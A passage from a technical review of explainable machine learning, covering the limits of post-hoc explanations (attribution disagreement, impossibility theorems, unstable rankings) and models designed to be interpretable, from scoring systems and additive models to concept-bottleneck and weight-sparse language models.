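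These averages cover many kinds of explanation and user, so explanations could still help in a particular setting. In the 2026 experiment by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, language models did predict other models better after reading those models' written explanations, but people may not get the same information from the text or may trust it too much.

### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

Explanations have had their clearest successes in debugging. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard benchmark. For many of the horse photographs, the heat map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained only a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had this text. The paper's title refers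 to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

The researchers then tested whether the classifier relied on the tag, as the map suggested. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The test data had not revealed the flaw because they came from the same source as the training data and contained the same tags.

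This discovery was possible because the tag occupied a small, fixed area that a heat map could highlight, and anyone who looked there could see at once that it was irrelevant. The tag also recurred in many photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this regularity to develop a program that groups similar heat maps, so that an analyst can inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. The snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment was also easy to see and recognise as irrelevant.

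Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens without these conditions in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers on data with planted cues and confirmed that the classifiers relied on them. They then tested whether someone who did not know the cue in advance could have discovered it from three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of training examples.

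The explanations were not effective for this purpose, and they did worst when the cue was something like a slight blur of the background. A blur has no specific location, so a map of important pixels has nothing distinctive to highlight. A concept score requires someone to think of the concept before testing it. An analyst who already suspects a blur can test for it directly by blurring some images and running the model on them.

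Feature attributions also produced false alarms, appearing to show that models relied on a cue they did not use. A suspicious heat map is therefore a reason to run an experiment like the one with the sports car, which would have shown no effect if the classifier had ignored the tag.

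## What can be concluded about a model from an explanation of one prediction?

Two explanation methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

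All but one of the data scientists thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six scores. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If the top three features are income, debt and age in one explanation and income, age and savings in the other, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

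Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. For a model that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large segments, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for each method's results to settle.

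In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory or publication behind a method, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and 36% had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

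### Errors and different questions

Some disagreements between explanations are errors. Two runs of KernelSHAP for the same prediction, with the same baseline and value function, estimate the same numbers, so if their results differ noticeably, at least one is inaccurate and needs more samples.

Two explanation methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient ranked debt first, while gradient times input gave it a score of zero.

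Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is probably because the methods in the first pair measure sensitivity, while those in the second multiply sensitivity by the distance from a baseline. The two approaches can rank features differently even for a linear model.

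Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement between methods was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. They suggest that complex models may cause different methods to produce different errors. Comparing rankings cannot show whether the methods disagree because of such errors or because they measure different things.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users then wouldn't have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree on a ranking of features that doesn't answer the user's question.

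### When an attribution cannot answer the question

A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect, though people often assume both. The refused applicant's debt, for example, can get a Shapley value of zero even though clearing it would win approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made the second assumption. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

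Bilodeau and colleagues treat such conclusions as hypothesis tests. Suppose a user wants to know whether a score rises or falls as income increases slightly, and must decide from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of answering correctly when the score rises, and sensitivity is the same probability when it falls. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that the user considers possible. A user who tosses a coin gets 50% on each, and one who always answers "rises" gets 100% and 0%. Either way, the two add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no use of the attribution can guarantee more than this:

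specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

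A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that feature is income, which runs from 0 to 10, and that the applicant's income is 5 and the baseline is 0. The output of each of the three models below changes linearly between the incomes shown.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Income's attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
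| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | score rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | score falls |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | score rises |

With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at 5 minus the score at 0. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, although more income helps in one and hurts in the other. Models A and C are identical near the applicant but have different attributions.

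The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behavior near the case and changes the model elsewhere until the baseline output produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends this to many features, because we can construct a separate function for each feature and add them up. The proof requires a baseline that includes some inputs outside the region the user is asking about, and a class of models flexible enough to contain the functions it constructs, such as neural networks with ReLU units.

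The worst case described by a theorem may not arise in the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the questions concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about.

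Attributions can still be correct when the theorem applies. The 0.3 for models A and B, for example, correctly gives the gap between the applicant and the baseline. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behavior these methods identify correctly, or to gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Extra knowledge about the model can also help, since a user who knew that the lender's score never falls as income rises could rule out model B.

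Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. The lender can find out whether more income would help by raising the income on the application and computing the new score. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, the lender can try random values from that range. If the output can change only at a limited rate, any sizeable effect must extend over many nearby values, so enough random trials will probably find it.

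One example is testing whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model's output by more than 1% when the pixel values change by 5%. Running the model about 20,000 times would detect such an effect with over 90% probability, without ever giving a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this approach suits narrow questions.

### What an explanation rules out

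While Bilodeau and colleagues consider what an attribution shows about the model near the case, Günther and colleagues ask whether any explanation narrows down the model's predictions for other cases. They begin with a class of functions, *F*, that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. The prediction reduces this class to F_predict, the functions that give the same output for the case. The explanation reduces it further to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

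Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

where "on S" refers to the combinations of predictions that the functions can make for those cases. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination that was possible before. Ruling out a function is not enough if another function with the same predictions on the sample remains.

Gradients are informative when the recipient knows the model is linear. Suppose a score depends only on income, and an applicant with an income of 5 has a score of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1. The only straight line that fits is 0.1 times income, so an applicant with an income of 6 must have a score of 0.6. Without the gradient, the score at 6 could be almost anything.

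The result changes if the recipient knows only that the model is very close to linear. The function

0.1x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

never differs from the straight line by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −0.9 and 1.1. Its gradient at one income therefore says nothing about the general trend. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for the whole class of such slightly wavy functions. Given any function in the class and any finite sample of other cases, they can change its slope at the explained case by altering it only in a tiny region around that case. All its predictions on the sample stay the same.

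Limiting how steep the function can be does not solve this problem, because the slope could still change abruptly. The recipient must also know a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Other kinds of explanation need similar guarantees.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
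| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees with a known maximum depth |

SHAP has the same problem, even though it uses the model's outputs for cases far from the one it explains. With the marginal value function, the Shapley values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the explained case. A deep enough tree can give every sampled case its own tiny leaf that contains none of the explained case's feature values, so it can make any predictions on the sample without changing the explanation. Collecting more explanations does not help, since Günther and colleagues extended their negative results to any finite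 number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap).

Two kinds of explanation are informative for decision trees of any depth. An anchor with exactly 100% precision guarantees the same decision for every case that satisfies its rule. A counterfactual that is certain to be the closest one guarantees that every case nearer to the original gets the original decision. The usual search methods rarely provide either guarantee.

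A provider can also make an ordinary counterfactual informative by giving its score and a limit on how fast scores can change. Suppose an application with an income of 7 would score 0.7, the threshold is 0.6, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of income. Then every otherwise identical application with an income between 6 and 8 would succeed.

Passing this test does not make an explanation useful. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so a case and its counterfactual occupy two of them and restrict the possibilities for the other six. By the same argument, a counterfactual is technically informative for a tree of depth 20, which can have over a million leaves. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

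An explanation that fails the test can still be useful. The definition concerns what a recipient can rule out with certainty, but an analyst may need only a promising guess to check. The heat map that drew attention to the source tag on the horse photographs was valuable because it supplied such a guess. Günther and colleagues accept such uses in debugging and data exploration. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where people may rely on an explanation without being able to test it. Their theorems cover only tabular data.

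These limits apply even when the provider of an explanation is honest. A provider can also shape explanations to hide what a model relies on, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Rankings that reverse after retraining

Even a correct account of one model may not hold for the next model trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this problem for global rankings, which order features by their average absolute SHAP value over many cases. They consider three properties. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order of importance in a given model, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

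Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse which of two features a model relies on more. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on debt. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of the models. The four-line proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, assumes only that two such models exist.

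Correlated features make such reversals likely because a model can make similar predictions with either one. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, are built one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Once the first tree has used one feature, most of the information the two share is already in the model, so later trees gain less from the other. If the features are almost equally useful, random choices during training can decide which one the first tree uses. The trees in a random forest are trained separately, so the forest tends to use the two features more evenly.

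A high correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In 50 models trained on measurements of breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate (how often their ranking reversed between models) of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. Some of the reversals came from using different test cases for each model. When Caraker and colleagues used the same test cases throughout, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

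They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 71 datasets (92%), at least one pair of features had an absolute correlation above 0.5. In 52 (68%), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models put the two features in the less common order. The share with an unstable pair was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable.

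The survey behind the 68% counted any correlated pair of features, including pairs of minor ones. Caraker and colleagues sometimes describe the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but that may happen much less often. The datasets were mostly machine learning benchmarks, and training included random sampling of records and features. In a separate test without such sampling, all 50 models trained on the same data gave identical rankings.

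The survey does not directly cover explanations of single predictions. Caraker and colleagues argue that these are, on average, at least as unstable as global rankings, because a global ranking averages out some of the variation between cases. However, they assume that averaging leaves the gap in importance between two features unchanged. For a particular applicant, one feature may matter far more than the other, which would make their order stable.

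Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. Real lending data may behave differently. In a set of 32,581 actual loans, they found three correlated pairs of features, but none was unstable in the global ranking.

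An explanation can still be correct for the model that made the decision even if retraining reverses the order of two features. But the reversal weakens broader claims, such as that income matters more than debt in lending. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. Averaging gives a more stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but that account may not match why a particular model refused an applicant.

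## How do models designed to be explainable differ?

An inherently interpretable model has a structure that lets a person read how it reached a prediction. Its explanation is the computation itself, so the two cannot differ the way a LIME surrogate can differ from a network. The explanation may still be hard to read, and readers may draw wrong conclusions from it.

The loan formula is such a model. For the approved applicant, its four terms are 0.2 as a starting score, 0.3 for steady income, 0.1 for low debt and 0.3 for having both, which add up to 0.9. The formula gives the joint effect its own term, whereas each attribution method gave this applicant only two numbers and had to fold the joint 0.3 into them. For the refused applicant with steady income and high debt, the last two terms are zero, and a reader can see that clearing the debt would add 0.4 to the score.

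The terms still depend on a choice of how to code the features. Recoding them as +1 and −1, as in the earlier SPEX example, leaves every applicant's score the same but changes the joint term's contribution for the approved applicant from 0.3 to 0.075. Both versions are exact, but the original measures effects from the applicant with neither feature, while the recoded one measures them from the average of the four kinds of applicant. As with Shapley values, anyone who quotes a single term should also give its baseline.

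### Scores, rules and trees

Doctors and courts used scoring systems long before machine learning. A person gets points for a few facts about them, and the total corresponds to a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a scoring system that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. This system estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

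| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 points means a risk of 27%, 1 point means 50%, 2 points means 73% and 3 points means 88%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for violating a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73%. At 25, the same person would get 1 point and a risk of 50%.

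Finding a short and accurate model is harder than reading one. Rudin describes the task as choosing the model that minimizes

share of training records misclassified + λ · size of the model

where the size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time, and may end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS, a newer program, finds the best possible list of if-then rules by proving that whole groups of lists cannot contain it. For criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to produce a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

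A decision tree or rule list explains a prediction by the conditions the case met along the way, but some of those conditions may not have mattered. Suppose the lender uses a tree that first checks income and then, if income is steady, checks debt. The refused applicant's path is "steady income, high debt, refuse". Applicants with high debt are refused whatever their income, but the path makes steady income look like part of the reason. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off by hand can be arbitrarily redundant, so even interpretable models need a program to compute their explanations. For trees and rule lists, such a program can efficiently find an explanation with no unnecessary conditions, whereas for many other models the task is NP-hard.

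### Additive models and the asthma patients

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A reader can explain one prediction by finding the height of each curve at the case's value for that feature. An explainable boosting machine learns these curves from many tiny decision trees. It takes the features in turn, and each tree uses a single feature to make a small correction. It then adds terms for a few pairs of features and can display these terms as heat maps.

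Adding a pair term would let an additive model recover the lender's formula exactly. Without it, the model gives the refused applicant the inaccurate score of 0.575 seen earlier.

Additive models gained attention in medicine through the pneumonia patients mentioned at the start, whose asthma appeared to lower their risk of death. In a 1990s project, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die much better than logistic regression did, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still chose not to use the network on patients, because a separate rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern in the same data. The network had probably learned the pattern too, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

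Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, training an additive model with pair terms on records from the same project. The asthma effect appeared as a term that doctors could remove or redraw without changing the others. The model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received faster care. Because every term was visible, people could find these patterns without suspecting them in advance.

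However, deleting a term may not remove the whole effect, because correlated features can carry part of it. Correlation also makes the terms less meaningful, as Mumuni and Mumuni warn about the coefficients of linear models. When the lender's records contained only applicants with both features or neither, the starting weights determined how much weight the final formula gave to income and how much to debt. Each resulting formula shows exactly how it computes a score, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from a larger weight on income that income predicts repayment better than debt, because the records cannot separate the two.

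In 2021, Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues found similar ambiguity in real data. GAMs trained in different ways had similar accuracy but sometimes quite different curves. Models that relied on very few features could also miss patterns that mattered for small groups of people.

### Networks with a readable final step

A curve for each pixel would be useless, so interpretable image models need other building blocks. The last layers of a prototype network, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compare parts of the new image with parts of training images. In a photo of a bird, the head might resemble a stored patch showing the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and the throat and feathers might resemble other patches from the same species. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. The list of matched patches is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a saliency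 map.

The similarity calculation remains hidden in the earlier layers, and its results may not agree with human judgement. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise too faint to notice could make a network match a head prototype to a bird's belly. In a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people often disagreed with a prototype network about which patches were similar. The explanations also led people to trust wrong predictions.

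A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the label, such as a bird's species, from those concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who developed this design in 2020, pointed out that a user can correct a concept the model has wrong, such as the wing colour, and see whether the predicted species changes.

The weakness of this design is leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a bottleneck model's only concept is steady income, and it gives applicants with steady income a score of 0.9 if their debt is low and 0.8 if it is high. A person reads both scores as "steady income", but the final layer can use the difference to detect debt, which does not appear in the explanation. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can leak enough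 information to predict labels that the named concepts should not help predict.

One defence is to train the final layer on the true yes-or-no concepts, so that it never learns to use such differences. This lowers accuracy. On a standard set of bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' model identified the species correctly in 76.0% of photographs when they trained its two parts separately and 80.1% when they trained them together. An ordinary network reached 82.5%.

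B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change the units throughout the network. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x. A B-cos unit keeps w at length 1 and computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x)

where cos(x, w) is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if it is at right angles to them. With B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), the input (0.6, 0.8) gives an output of 1. The input (1, 0) has the same length but gives only 0.36, where an ordinary unit would give 0.6. Because only well-aligned inputs produce strong outputs, training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

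For any given image, the whole network then reduces to one set of weights that, multiplied by the pixels, gives the exact output. These weights often look like the object when displayed as a picture, but they hold only for that image. For the input (1, 0), the second feature contributes zero, yet raising it to 0.5 would increase the output from 0.36 to 0.89. A user who took the zero to mean that the feature didn't matter would make the same mistake as with gradient times input.

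### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to follow. If a simple explanation matched such a model everywhere, it could replace the model, so any explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, people cannot tell whether their own case is in the 10% where it fails.

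A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race.

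This part of the argument works best against surrogates, since a counterfactual can be completely correct without being able to replace the model. Rudin still considers counterfactuals insufficient, because people often need to combine a prediction with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see that and could adjust for it.

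Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter from a survey. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error.

Rudin's main evidence that such complexity is unnecessary is that the three CORELS rules were about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County. But neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right for about 65% of defendants there, and that a model using only age and number of prior convictions did as well. COMPAS may not be complicated, either. Judging by its documentation, people could probably understand it if the company published it.

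Rudin also gives a reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The argument does not prove that one exists, and it is most convincing where outcomes are noisy, as with repayment or rearrest, because noise limits how well even the best model can do. It gives less reason to expect a readable model that recognises birds from pixels.

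The loan records show the appeal of the argument and a complication. Suppose the lender has records of 100 borrowers of each of the four kinds and wants a yes-or-no prediction of repayment. The rule "steady income and low debt" gets 110 of the 400 wrong. The rule "steady income" also gets 110 wrong and is easier to read. But the first rule predicts that the applicant with steady income and high debt won't repay, while the second predicts that they will. Neither accuracy nor readability can settle which rule to use, although either rule would at least make the choice visible.

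Companies have little reason to look for interpretable models, because they can charge for a secret score but not for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

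### The replies

Some critics doubt that a good interpretable model will always be available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that many real problems are hard to solve with such models, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

*Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable models in medicine, illustrates the dilemma with two invented models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements with a clear physiological meaning and detects 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would identify 100 more. The paper first responds that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little effort into the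 interpretable alternative. That may be true, but it does not help a hospital choosing between the two today. It would also need to know how many false alarms each model raises, which the example leaves out.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, but considers this preferable to a flawed decision. People may also fail to use a readable model well. In the experiments on apartment prices described earlier, people who could see a linear model's coefficients were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

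Formal results on post-hoc explanations give Rudin some support. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If so, the models we can explain reliably after training are close to those we could have designed to be readable.

### How much accuracy they lose

Models designed to be explainable usually lose little accuracy on tabular data, where each column already means something. Caruana and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.858 on the pneumonia records, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. When Harsha Nori and colleagues released explainable boosting machines as software in 2019, they reported an AUC of 0.928 for predicting high incomes from census records. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, scored 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907.

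In 2024, Sven Kruschel and colleagues ran a larger comparison of seven kinds of additive model and seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But additive models can still be slightly less accurate than the best alternatives. In TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, explainable boosting machines ranked below the leading boosted-tree programs.

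Rudin argues that the trade-off can even reverse, because people who understand a model can find errors in its data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. Benchmarks with fixed datasets cannot measure this benefit.

For images, the loss depends on how much the design restricts the network.

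| Design | Task | Interpretable version | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 200 bird species | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained together | 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| B-cos network | 1,000 ImageNet categories | 75.9% | 76.1% |

The B-cos network loses the least accuracy, but its explanation is the least specific. It shows which pixels contributed to the prediction, but doesn't identify a concept or a similar example. These figures come from networks of moderate size and may not apply to the largest image models.

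### A language model with a layer of concepts

A language model has no short list of features to begin with, so the company Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into one. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it works. Just before the model chooses a word, it has an internal list of numbers, h, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

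h = k + u + ε

Here k combines about 33,000 named concepts, u combines about 100,000 that the model learned on its own, and ε is whatever remains. The score of each possible next word is a linear function of h, so it divides exactly into one contribution per concept plus a remainder. When the model answered a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the largest contributions included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

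*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the concept layer, including concepts without names. If named concepts contributed 2 units, unnamed ones 2.2 and the remainder 0.8, the concept layer's share would be 84%, but a person could read only the 40% that came from named concepts. The breakdown also covers only what happens after the main network has run. It shows that the concept "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score, but not how the network computed that the concept applied. Guide Labs says its guarantee covers specified questions about an output, not every part of the network.

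The named concepts depend on the quality of their labels, which an automated system assigned to more than a trillion tokens of text. In a small test with 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted lists of characteristic words. On average, they gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. Leakage is a risk here too. To limit it, Guide Labs often fed the final layer the correct concepts instead of the model's own predictions during the main training run.

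Steerling-8B can also trace an output to words in the prompt and to training texts, but less directly. For the prompt, it uses integrated gradients with a "masked word" symbol as the baseline. This baseline is more natural than a row of zeros because the model was trained to fill in masked words. However, the method also runs the model on blends of the symbol and the real word, which do not occur in masked training text.

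Guide Labs retrieves training passages whose representations resemble that of the output. The announcement describes these as the data that "drove the output", but the technical paper claims only similarity, not influence. Guide Labs left this feature out of the public software but included it in Clarity, a platform it opened to invited users in June 2026.

If concepts determine the output, changing them should change the text. This worked only partly after the main training run. Strengthening a concept inside the model brought it into the text slightly more often than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was much worse, with a quality score of 0.97 out of 2 compared with 1.59 for prompting. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Guide Labs traced the problem to the absence of such changes in training and added them in a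 later stage.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and it beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023. To measure how the concepts affect performance, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without them. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The largest of these smaller models used about 1/250 of the computation used for Steerling-8B, so the estimate for the full-sized model is an extrapolation.

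### A language model with few connections

OpenAI's approach simplifies the whole network instead of adding a readable layer at the end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, so it is practical to follow them.

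The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with every other unit held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

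The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark, one showing that it is a quotation mark and the other showing whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention unit uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

The researchers used a model's circuit for nested lists to predict when the model would fail. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. In a longer list, the same two brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls and the model should treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than a plausible diagram would be,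 because they derived the failure from the circuit before they observed it.

These models are interpretable in a weaker sense than the loan formula, because nobody can read a prediction directly from the weights. A program has to extract a circuit first, and each of the three circuits the researchers explained in detail took about a day of work. They chose those three because they looked simple. More complex tasks still involved units that served several purposes.

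Weight sparsity also reduces capability far more than Steerling-8B's design does. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the approach to produce a frontier model. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, or training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception. In early tests of mirroring, they changed the "single or double" signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the wrong quotation mark.

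A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated how interpretable ordinary networks are. They found that individual units in the MLP layers of ordinary language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this holds widely, ordinary models may already have some of the readability that resource-intensive sparse training provides. Even with a description of each unit, though, researchers would still have to trace how thousands of them combine in one prediction.
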